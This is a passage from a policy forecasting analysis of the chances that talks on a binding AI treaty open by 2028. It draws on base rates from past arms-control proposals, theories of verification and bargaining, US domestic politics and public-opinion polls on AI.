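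This also gives some support to the assumption that half of negotiations succeed, one of the two success rates used earlier to convert treaty forecasts into forecasts of talks. But the governments Poast studied were looking for allies against a common threat, whereas the United States and China would be negotiating as rivals. His figure also has no deadline. Both differences suggest that the success rate for a US-China treaty by a given date is below 50%, which would make the gap between the chance of talks and the chance of a signature larger.

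Even Poast's data leave out governments that never negotiated with each other. As Kim notes in his review, the book explains what happens once negotiations begin, but not why they begin. Another reviewer, Scott Wolford, points out that governments choose whom to negotiate with based on what they already know about each other. If they avoid unreliable partners, nearly all the governments that negotiate will be reliable, and reliability will appear to have no effect on success. Similarly, a dataset of negotiations could make rivalry look harmless because the bitterest rivals never opened talks.

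### Where the rate could be wrong

The table almost certainly leaves out many forgotten failures. Suppose it is missing ten proposals whose sponsors each gave up after ten years. Including them would add 100 years of waiting and no starts, so the rate would fall to 12 ÷ 294.0 = 0.041 starts per year of waiting, and the chance of a start by the end of 2028 would fall from 12% to 8%.

Leaving out forgotten proposals distorts the figures most for young ideas such as Singapore's framework convention. Seven proposals in the table went to UN bodies that can decide by vote, and three of them (43%) reached talks within 2.07 years. That rate is a poor estimate for Singapore's idea because the plastics and pandemic proposals already had strong backing when governments formally made them, whereas Balakrishnan asked states to explore an option. If three similar suggestions were forgotten for every one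 of the seven in the table, the share that reached talks in that time would be 3 out of 28, or 11%.

The choice of starting date is also partly arbitrary. NTI's history of the fissile material proposal includes at least three possible dates. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. In 1964 it submitted a paper on inspecting a production cut-off, and in 1993 President Clinton called for a separate treaty. The table uses 1993. Starting from 1946 instead would add 47 years of waiting and lower the overall estimate from 12% to 10%.

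For biological weapons, the start and end dates of the wait are both disputable. In the table, the wait is eleven months, from a British working paper of 6 August 1968 (CBW Events, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*) to July 1969, when Britain gave the Geneva committee a draft convention (UK Parliament, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also dates the negotiations from 1969. But Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, traces the UN discussions to proposals made in 1966. He writes that governments did not generally agree to negotiate a separate biological treaty until 1971, because many had wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. By his dates, the wait was more than four years.

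The estimate can depend even more on what counts as the start of negotiations. In March 1995, the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Eighteen-Nation Committee, agreed to set up a committee to negotiate a fissile material treaty. That committee never started work. The conference appointed another in 1998 but did not reconvene it the next year. A similar decision on AI would be enough for a yes on the UN or weapons question, but not on the US-China question. Counting the 1995 decision as a start, after a wait of a year and a half, raises the overall estimate from 12% to 15%. A notice at the top of NTI's page describes the treaty as "still being negotiated", but the text below says that negotiations have not begun.

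The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same however long a proposal has waited. In the table it falls sharply.

| Time since first proposal | Starts | Years spent waiting | Starts per year | Chance of a start over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two years | 4 | 28.1 | 0.142 | 25% |
| Two to seven years | 5 | 47.5 | 0.105 | 19% |
| After seven years | 3 | 118.4 | 0.025 | 5% |

The rate at which proposals reach talks may fall partly because of the wait itself, as sponsors lose interest and objectors get used to saying no. But it would fall even if waiting did no harm, because the easy subjects reach talks early and the hard ones remain. Either way, a proposal's age helps predict whether it will reach talks. Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, so that proposal belongs in the last row of the table. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*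 (Deen, 2026) fairly describes how such proposals usually fare, although three of the seven in the table that waited longer than seven years eventually reached talks.

The rate may also have changed over the decades. Of the seven proposals that asked leading powers to limit themselves, four led to negotiations, all of which began by 1984. Later talks on comprehensive test-ban and nuclear arms treaties continued earlier efforts. A forecaster who believes that great powers have become less willing to start talks on new subjects should therefore go below 7%, towards the bottom of the 3% to 16% range.

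### Consensus, majority votes and willing states

Five of the sixteen subjects (non-proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons, space and fissile material) went to the Geneva disarmament body, which has had several names and works by consensus. Three of them reached talks over a combined 98.1 years of waiting, a rate of 0.031 per year, which gives a 6% chance of talks by the end of 2028. Seven subjects went to UN bodies that can vote. Six of those subjects reached talks over a combined 74.7 years of waiting, a rate of 0.080 per year, which gives a 15% chance by the same date.

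The voting rule can't explain the whole difference, because the consensus forum dealt with weapons while the other bodies worked mostly on the environment and health. Consensus also does little to slow talks that the main powers want. According to UNODA, the superpowers submitted identical drafts of the biological weapons convention on 5 August 1971, and the Geneva committee finished its work less than eight weeks later.

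But when even one determined state is opposed, a consensus forum can stay stuck for decades. Pakistan has long blocked talks on fissile material because a ban on future production would leave India with a larger stockpile. One veto also encourages others. Dawn reported that Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, argued in a speech that if there was no consensus on fissile material, there was none on nuclear disarmament or an arms race in space either. An objector can also obstruct talks by disputing procedure. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening day of the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons.

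A forum can set up new working groups even when its negotiations are blocked. In June 2024 the Conference on Disarmament set up five subsidiary bodies to advance work on every item on its agenda, according to the decision reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). New working groups at this conference have many times failed to lead to negotiations.

States can start negotiations much faster when they stop waiting for consensus, and in the following three cases most of the delay came before governments decided to proceed without the objectors. In May 1996, members of the CCW failed to agree on banning landmines. That October, Canada invited governments to return within about a year to sign a ban, and formal negotiations opened in Oslo eleven months later. The first Oslo meeting on cluster munitions came only three months after a CCW conference failed to agree on a mandate. The nuclear powers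 had refused talks on prohibiting nuclear weapons for two decades, but negotiations opened three months after the General Assembly voted for them.

This route can lead to a yes on the UN and weapons questions, but not on the US-China question, which requires both governments to take part in the negotiations.

The starting estimate for autonomous weapons depends heavily on which past treaty they are compared with. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties left the consensus forum because they thought a ban would change behaviour even without the largest military powers. Supporters of a fissile material treaty have mostly stayed because, according to NTI, a cut-off would have little value unless all or most of the countries able to make such material joined. For the weapons question, 5% is too low a starting point if the governments that want rules on autonomous weapons come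 to see them as similar to landmines. It is about right if those governments agree with Japan that a treaty needs the countries with the most advanced technology, since they would then have much less reason to leave.

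## Security incentives for and against opening talks

Rivals seldom agree to limit an arms race, even though doing so could save them money and avoid danger. Proposals that would limit the leading powers themselves have rarely led to talks, and that historical rate implies only about a 7% chance that serious negotiations toward a binding AI treaty will begin by the end of 2028. The right estimate for AI could be higher or lower, depending partly on how Washington and Beijing think an agreement would affect their security.

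### What inspectors would see

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would catch cheating at once and their government would respond, so neither side would need to trust the other.

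Inspectors also see things unrelated to compliance. Those who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain by exploiting what it learns. If deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement will work.

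Weapons inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War threatened Saddam Hussein's personal security. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Full access would have shown that he had no banned weapons, but it would also have helped his enemies reach him. American officials took his refusal to grant it as evidence of weapons.

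Governments can avoid the problem when they can check an agreement from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build them and spies could easily see them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, since factories making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would also discover how low its stocks of war material were.

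These cases make the theory plausible, but it is easier to call a security risk severe once an agreement has failed. The theory is also about whether states reach agreements, and they can open talks without knowing whether an agreement is possible.

### A simple calculation

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, and would lose 40 if its rival cheated undetected. Let *q* be the probability of undetected cheating. The agreement pays when

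10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* > 0,

which means that *q* must be below 20%. If inspections also expose secrets, at a security cost of 4, the condition becomes

10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* − 4 > 0,

and *q* must be below 12%.

More intrusive inspections make undetected cheating less likely, but they expose more. The next table compares three arrangements, with invented figures.

| Inspections | Chance of undetected cheating | Security cost | Value of the agreement |
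|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 | −5 |
| Declared sites only | 10% | 4 | +1 |
| Any site at any time | 2% | 12 | −3 |

Only inspections of declared sites make the agreement worthwhile, and even they would not if their security cost rose from 4 to 6.

Both governments must benefit from the agreement, and the one with the better technology has less to gain from restraint. If it values restraint at 5 instead of 10, and the burden of inspections is still 4, it benefits only if *q* is below about 2%. If it values restraint at 4 or less, the agreement isn't worthwhile even with perfect detection.

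If undetected cheating could give the rival a decisive advantage, the loss might be 100 instead of 40. A government that valued restraint at 10 would then need *q* to be below about 5%. Advanced AI may therefore need stricter verification than weapons that affect the balance of power less.

### Why rivals hold out for better terms

Political scientists long argued that rivals cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for many years, because each can punish cheating later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this but argued that expecting a long relationship can also delay agreement. Before governments can enforce an agreement, they must choose among many possible versions, and they will disagree about which is best. The longer the agreement will last, the more each side gains from better terms, and the longer it may hold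 out for them.

Suppose a government can have a twenty-year agreement worth 10 today. If it waits a year, continued competition will cost it 3, but there is an even chance that the rival will offer terms worth 18. Otherwise the original terms will still be available. Waiting is then worth

(0.5 × 18) + (0.5 × 10) − 3 = 11,

so the government waits. A ten-year agreement would halve the benefits but not the cost of waiting, which would make waiting worth

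(0.5 × 9) + (0.5 × 5) − 3 = 4.

Accepting the ten-year agreement today is worth 5, so the government accepts it.

Fearon's main historical example is the early Cold War. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected Moscow to give way first. Fearon offers this as a preliminary test of his theory and acknowledges that complexity, scientific disagreement and domestic politics also delay agreements.

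The American and Chinese governments could both reason about AI as Dulles did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Officials in Washington may expect chip export controls to widen that lead, while officials in Beijing may expect Chinese chips and better algorithms to close it. These expectations can't both be right, but each would give the government that holds it a reason to wait.

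Export controls also give Washington something to trade in talks, and give China a reason to make their removal a condition of joining. Controls on chipmaking equipment help keep chip production in a few places, which makes new chips easier to track. But they also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which foreign governments would find harder to monitor.

A very large AI advantage could undermine the threat of later punishment, which works only if the victim can still punish. Fearon notes that retaliation can lose its force when present events change the future balance of power. If a country thought that reaching superintelligent AI first would give it lasting dominance, it would have little reason to accept limits. Its rival would have good reason to want limits but could not trust the country's promise to respect them.

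#### Terms for leaving an agreement

Finke proposes terms that might make governments more willing to join. An initial five-year agreement would limit the computing power used for training while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

Fearon's reasoning implies that a short agreement should also be easier to reach, because less depends on its terms. Fearon observes that governments usually settle short-term agreements fairly quickly, such as those to intervene together in currency markets. But a short agreement gives companies time to prepare for when its limits end, and Finke recognises that its expiry could become a target for lobbying.

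Under Finke's terms, a party could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so the parties would have time to react if an outsider began building one. Such short notice is not unusual, since New START, the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, required three months. It reassures governments that fear being trapped in a bad agreement, but worries those that fear a sudden return to racing. An exit clause could therefore help talks to open, but then become one of the hardest points to settle.

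### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider how easily an outsider can tell the military uses of a technology that states might limit from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in other military and commercial work. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart, and they will see more secrets in the process if the technology is more deeply embedded.

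*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with missiles and biology. A missile silo is large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain valuable trade secrets. Nuclear technology falls between them. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but such plants are separate enough from other military work that states have accepted inspectors.

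The same chips can train a medical model or a military one, and companies and armies use AI for many other tasks, so a treaty covering all military AI looks close to impossible to verify. A rule about large training runs is more promising because those runs need large numbers of chips, a great deal of power and a building to house them.

#### What monitors could learn

Daley considers a fairly modest agreement. The United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Both countries could still train models as large as they liked. Talks on such an agreement would count for the US-China question.

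| Evidence | What it could show | What else it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | Relatively little, since rivals can already collect much of this |
| Chip inventories | Whether a site has more chips than its owner declared | How quickly the country could mobilise computing power |
| Records of chip use | Whether a run is larger than its owner declared | The pace of a laboratory's experiments, and how often its chips fail |
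| Direct checks on the training work | Whether the chips are training a model, and by what methods | Trade secrets and national-security projects |

Cryptographic tools might let a chip prove that its owner followed the rules without revealing what the chip was used to train. Daley considers this promising but unproven against a determined government.

He also warns that the difficulties can make one another worse. A government that fears spying will release less data, so its rival will be less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home can then demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools may not break this cycle, because a tool that finds more violations in the data can also find more secrets.

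Governments would find a limit on AI training harder to accept than a duty to declare it. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement would give up the American lead in AI and risk leaking sensitive information. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough because each country would suspect the other of hiding chips.

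One proposal is to start with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as political support grows. The early measures matter most for forecasting because a binding agreement to exchange information about large training runs is far more plausible by the end of 2028 than a ban on such runs, and talks on either would count as negotiations toward a binding AI treaty.

### Whether delay makes limits harder to check

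AI is changing in ways that could make today's monitoring plans obsolete before anyone adopts them, whereas a satellite can still count missile silos years after negotiators agree on a limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes several of these changes. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped to write the Scher draft, so he already favours strict limits, but the technical concerns don't depend on accepting that policy.

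Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train an equally capable model. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, the limit in the Scher draft, an equally capable one would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> in two years at the slower rate and 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> at the faster one. The draft would leave runs below 10<sup>22</sup> unmonitored, so at the faster rate anyone could by then train such a model without supervision.

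Developers are also learning to spread training across many sites, each of which might be too small to attract attention. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres. Even if that remains true, the number of chips elsewhere could grow large enough for a dangerous training run.

Barnett thinks creating a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. An agreement reached after such a model existed would have to control how people used it as well as how developers trained new ones.

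Monitoring could also improve, for example if new chips report their location or engineers find better ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets. But improved monitoring helps only if governments install it before too many unmonitored chips are in use. Delay therefore probably makes strict limits harder to verify, although nobody can say by how much.

Even so, governments may not hurry. In the trade talks that ended in 1967, negotiators made their key concessions only just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. That deadline worked because everyone knew when it was. Barnett acknowledges that AI has no equivalent date, and that governments may learn only afterwards that they waited too long. Without a date, each side has little reason to concede first, even if it has been warned.

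### Verification first or talks first

Good historical evidence supports the view that governments need workable verification before they negotiate. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that arms control without them was dangerous. Fearon judges that the talks of that decade were not serious, especially on the American side, because Dulles was more interested in winning over public opinion. A proposed freeze on nuclear missiles failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman argue that the later strategic arms talks succeeded because satellites had become good enough to monitor missiles without inspectors. The wait for satellites may partly explain why those talks opened almost six years after the first American proposal.

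The test-ban negotiations are also evidence for this view. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

But those negotiations also support the opposite view, that states open talks in order to work out verification. Formal talks on a test ban began in 1958, when inspections were far from settled. The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles are an even better example. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own most sensitive sites. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, they devised a sensor that could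 identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Negotiators were still disputing verification in the last stages of the talks, after they had settled the limits.

Experts can also begin technical work before their governments begin negotiating. Daley describes a scientific group that spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the comprehensive test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI experts would have to work much faster, and that group had the advantage of an established arms control process.

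The second view is the better guide to whether talks will start, because governments have opened talks before settling how to verify compliance. Such talks are more likely to stall or to produce a narrower agreement. This history is a reason to favour the upper end of the 10% to 20% chance of talks implied by the Metaculus crowd's treaty forecast. It also means that a breakthrough in chip monitoring should raise a treaty forecast more than a forecast of talks.

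Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit on AI development. If those signs appeared before adequate safeguards existed, they would slow or stop specified work. She regards perfect verification as impossible and aims to make the risks and consequences of cheating serious enough that neither side would try it. Her plan would reduce the verification problem but not remove it, because each government would still need to know what was happening inside the other's laboratories.

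#### Other reasons to negotiate

Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that analysts should ask why adversaries negotiate before asking how to enforce an agreement. Mutual restraint is only one possible reason. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three purposes: disarmament, stability and advantage. The Nixon administration pursued all three when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Similarly, the United States might open AI talks to slow a Chinese programme it considered dangerous, and China might join them in the hope of loosening American chip controls.

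The United States and China might also want to keep other countries from catching up. Cameron argues in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Because the United States and China lead in AI, they could have a similar interest in stopping other countries from developing the most dangerous systems. They currently seem more worried about each other, but an attack by a third party using advanced AI could change that.

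### Changes that should move the forecasts

The inspection problem matters most for the US-China question. It is a much smaller obstacle to a UN mandate, because a framework convention could leave inspections to later protocols. It would be a bigger obstacle if the proposed text required governments to open their AI companies to foreign inspectors.

Autonomous weapons would be difficult to inspect because a drone that chooses its own targets can look the same as a remotely piloted one and differ only in its software. Rules on their use would need less access for inspectors than a ban on owning them, but violations might be discovered only after an attack. Supporters who mainly want to establish a legal standard could accept that, but those who want to restrain the major military powers may not.

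Fearon points out that in negotiations among many states, a state that refuses to compromise risks being left out if the others can make an agreement without it. This threat is weak against the United States and Russia as long as countries such as Japan think that weapons rules need to include the major military powers. It would become stronger if those countries were willing to go ahead without the major powers.

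| Observable change | US-China question | UN question | Weapons question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington or Beijing offers to declare large training runs if the other does too | Large rise | Small rise | No change |
| American and Chinese government experts jointly test ways to monitor chips | Moderate rise | Small rise | No change |
| The American lead grows well beyond seven months, and officials call it decisive | Moderate fall | Small fall | No change |
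| A developer trains a leading model across many small sites | Small fall | Little change | No change |
| A draft UN resolution on a framework convention leaves inspections for later | Little change | Moderate rise | No change |
| A major military power accepts binding rules on how it uses autonomous weapons | No change | Little change | Large rise |
| More armed forces come to depend on autonomous weapons in combat | No change | No change | Moderate fall |

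An offer to exchange declarations would be especially informative because neither the US nor China has publicly made one. It might justify doubling a low probability estimate for the US-China question. Joint tests would be weaker evidence, since governments can support technical work for years without negotiating, and tests by academics would be weaker still.

Changes in export controls are harder to interpret. If Washington relaxed them to sell more chips or settle a tariff dispute, the forecast should barely move. If it offered to relax them in return for monitoring of Chinese data centres, the forecast should rise substantially, even if Beijing rejected the first offer. New restrictions would usually justify a small reduction, unless officials presented them as pressure to bring China into talks and said what China would have to do to have them lifted.

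## Domestic politics in Washington, Beijing and other capitals

An agreement that would make two countries safer can still fail if one of their leaders can't get it accepted at home. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game. Negotiators look for terms they can both accept, and each also needs the approval of people at home who could block the agreement. The two levels overlap because negotiators think about that approval from the start.

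### How approval at home limits a deal

Putnam calls the set of agreements that could win approval within a country its win-set. A deal is possible only if the win-sets overlap. Suppose the United States and China are bargaining only over how many data centre inspections to allow each year. The Senate would approve any agreement with at least 6, and Chinese leaders would accept up to 10, so any number from 6 to 10 would work. If senators insist on at least 9, American negotiators may get better terms, because they can truthfully say that the Senate will accept nothing less. But if senators insist on at least 11, there can be no deal.

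Putnam's theory covers approval by anyone whose consent or cooperation an agreement needs, such as ministries, armed forces and interest groups, with or without a vote. Japan's military, for example, had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The theory therefore applies to China as well as to democracies.

Talks can end early if negotiators expect a deal to be rejected at home. According to Putnam, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages in the 1980s, but their negotiations collapsed once the public found out. A government may also doubt that its counterpart can get a treaty approved. Beijing could believe that an American president sincerely wanted an AI treaty and still doubt that he could find sixty-seven senators to vote for it.

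International negotiations can also help leaders adopt policies they could not adopt otherwise. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and President Carter agreed to let American oil prices rise. Some German officials had already wanted a stimulus, and some of Carter's advisers had wanted higher oil prices, but neither group had won the argument at home. Putnam concludes that the package was possible only because a powerful minority in each government already favoured what foreigners were asking for. Someone forecasting AI talks should look for similar minorities in Washington and Beijing.

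Governments can open talks before they know whether any agreement could win domestic approval in all the countries involved, so opposition at home should lower a forecast of talks less than a forecast of a treaty.

### Washington

An American president can open talks without asking Congress. Donald Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029, three weeks after the deadline for the US-China question, so the answer depends on him unless he leaves office early.

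Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Just before his September summit with Xi, he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" That week, Bessent proposed the AI incident channel. Roytburg sees this as a sign that the administration's public position doesn't fully match its private diplomacy.

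The two can be reconciled because an incident channel doesn't slow anyone's AI development. The dialogue is good evidence that Trump will let officials discuss AI with China, but weak evidence that he would accept limits.

The administration has also accepted some safety measures at home, as long as they are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September. The accord could make a treaty seem less necessary, since officials can say that companies are already dealing with the risks. But it could also produce auditors and standards that negotiators later use. Neither effect is likely to be large by 2028, so the accord alone should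 barely change the forecast.

#### What a Democratic Congress can do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Congress can also pay for research on verification, demand reports from the administration and pass resolutions urging it to negotiate. But Congress cannot appoint negotiators or send them to meet Chinese counterparts. Trump could veto a bill restricting AI, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

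Congress can force a policy on a president who opposes it, but that may not be enough to start international negotiations. In 1992 it put a moratorium on American nuclear tests into a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed although he opposed the moratorium. Multilateral talks on a comprehensive test ban did not open until January 1994, after Bill Clinton had replaced him. Congress could similarly attach AI rules, such as a requirement that companies report large training runs to the government, to a bill that Trump wants. American negotiators would then have something to offer in exchange for similar reports from China. But no new president is due to take office before the deadline, so the offer would probably have to come from Trump's administration.

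Congress is also poor at preventing talks. In 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries from new limits or seriously harmed the American economy. The Clinton administration kept negotiating and signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but never submitted it to the Senate. A president can therefore pursue talks even when ratification looks hopeless.

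#### Why hawks find treaties easier to sell

Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972 gave rise to the idea that only a politician with a record of toughness can make peace with an adversary. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* that dovish presidents can do it too, but must make larger concessions to win ratification.

They start with a model in which the president knows whether the rival will keep its promises, but most senators do not. Each politician values an outcome at

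(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*),

where *m* is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, *r* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician cares about international influence compared with consumption at home. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

Suppose both countries spend 25%, and a treaty would cut this to 15%. The next table shows how much a dove with a *g* of 0.64 and a hawk with a *g* of 1.44 would value each outcome. Both *g* values are invented for the example.

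| | No treaty | Both countries cut | The rival cheats and keeps spending 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Hawk | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

Senators can take a hawk's signature as reassurance that the treaty is safe, because he would sign only if he expected the rival to comply. A dove's signature gives them no such reassurance, because he wants to spend less on the military anyway and would sign even if he expected the rival to cheat.

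A dovish president can overcome this problem by winning the support of a well-informed hawkish senator. The president usually has to offer something in return, such as more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and her co-authors call this concession the ratification premium.

They test the argument on two pairs of nuclear treaties, each with one signed by a Republican president and one by a Democrat. Nixon's SALT I and George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty passed easily. Barack Obama had to promise a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal to get New START approved. Jimmy Carter was close to a similar bargain over SALT II when a series of crises turned opinion against the Soviet Union, and he gave up on ratification. These cases fit the model well, but four treaties are too few to show how large the advantage is, especially since their terms and circumstances differed.

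The longer record is consistent with this. Since 1945, the Senate has eventually approved all nine major arms control treaties signed by Republican presidents and four of the six signed by Democrats. Kreps and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant. If the two failures had fallen at random among the fifteen treaties, there would have been about a one-in-seven chance that both were treaties signed by Democrats.

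Who opens talks matters more for forecasting whether they begin. Of the past proposals that required leading powers to limit themselves, four led to talks, all under Republican presidents. Republicans held the White House for about 60% of the period from the first of those proposals in 1954 to the last time talks opened, in 1984, so chance alone would produce this result about 13% of the time (0.60<sup>4</sup>). This is only weak evidence that hawks have an advantage in opening talks.

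Trump would probably have this advantage if he wanted an AI treaty. Republican senators would find it hard to call him soft on China, and Democrats have a record of supporting Republican presidents' treaties. At least 96% of the Democratic senators who voted backed each of the nine treaties. Only 32% of Republicans backed New START, and 7% backed the comprehensive test ban, which the Senate rejected in 1999. If Democrats had 52 senators and all of them voted for an AI treaty, it would still need 15 of the other 48, or 31%.

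But the model also includes a type of hawk who signs no treaty, because he won't make even the smallest cuts his rival would accept. On AI, Trump's public statements put him in that group for now. His reputation would help a treaty pass if he changed his mind, but it does not make him likely to do so.

The model fits AI imperfectly. It is about military spending, but limits on AI would also cost companies money and might delay medical or scientific advances. The closest equivalent to the model's dove is a politician who would pause American AI development whatever China did. Such a politician would have trouble persuading sceptical colleagues that an agreement with China was safe.

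#### What pollsters asked

Many Americans want AI development to slow down, but far fewer support working with other countries. An AP-NORC poll that Fortune reported in October 2026 found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Around eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

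Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. They also strongly supported safety standards after being reminded that these might slow development.

Support for AI regulation is weaker when poll questions mention other countries. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which voters split almost evenly over whether to coordinate with other countries. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. In *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but only 55% supported coordinating standards with allies. Coordination with China would presumably be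 less popular. In *U.S.-China Relations* (YouGov, 2026), 16% of Americans had a favourable opinion of Xi and 44% an unfavourable one.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults, who read background information and arguments on both sides before answering. According to the University of Maryland, whose Program for Public Consultation ran the survey, 74% favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats supported it about equally, although overall support had fallen from 81% in 2024.

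| Poll | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, reported by Fortune | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What American AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
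| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Fox News, reported by Balara | Coordinate with other countries, or act independently | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently |
| University of Maryland | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an enforcement agency | 74% favour |

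In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for a temporary ban depended on the alternative offered, falling from 63% when it was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory standards. So the figure in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) doesn't show how many voters would choose a pause over milder rules, let alone over a treaty with China.

Voters can also have conflicting preferences. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a March 2025 survey in which majorities wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. Majorities also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China's progress. A treaty that limited both countries would satisfy the first preference but might frustrate the second.

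Even when a clear majority of the public supports a treaty, talks often don't follow. The best evidence is a 2025 poll in which three-quarters of Americans, with hardly any difference between the parties, favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the US government helped block negotiations on these weapons. Most voters probably didn't notice. Public awareness was also low shortly before the Senate voted on New START in 2010, when a Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues found that 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

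AI is more prominent than New START was, but it decides few votes. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters listed AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not list AI. Trump is also barred from running again, so he has less reason than most presidents to follow the polls.

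Another poll showing that Americans are worried about AI should therefore change a forecast very little. A sharp rise in the share who name AI as a top issue would be more informative, because members of Congress would then have more reason to press the president about AI.

#### Companies on both sides

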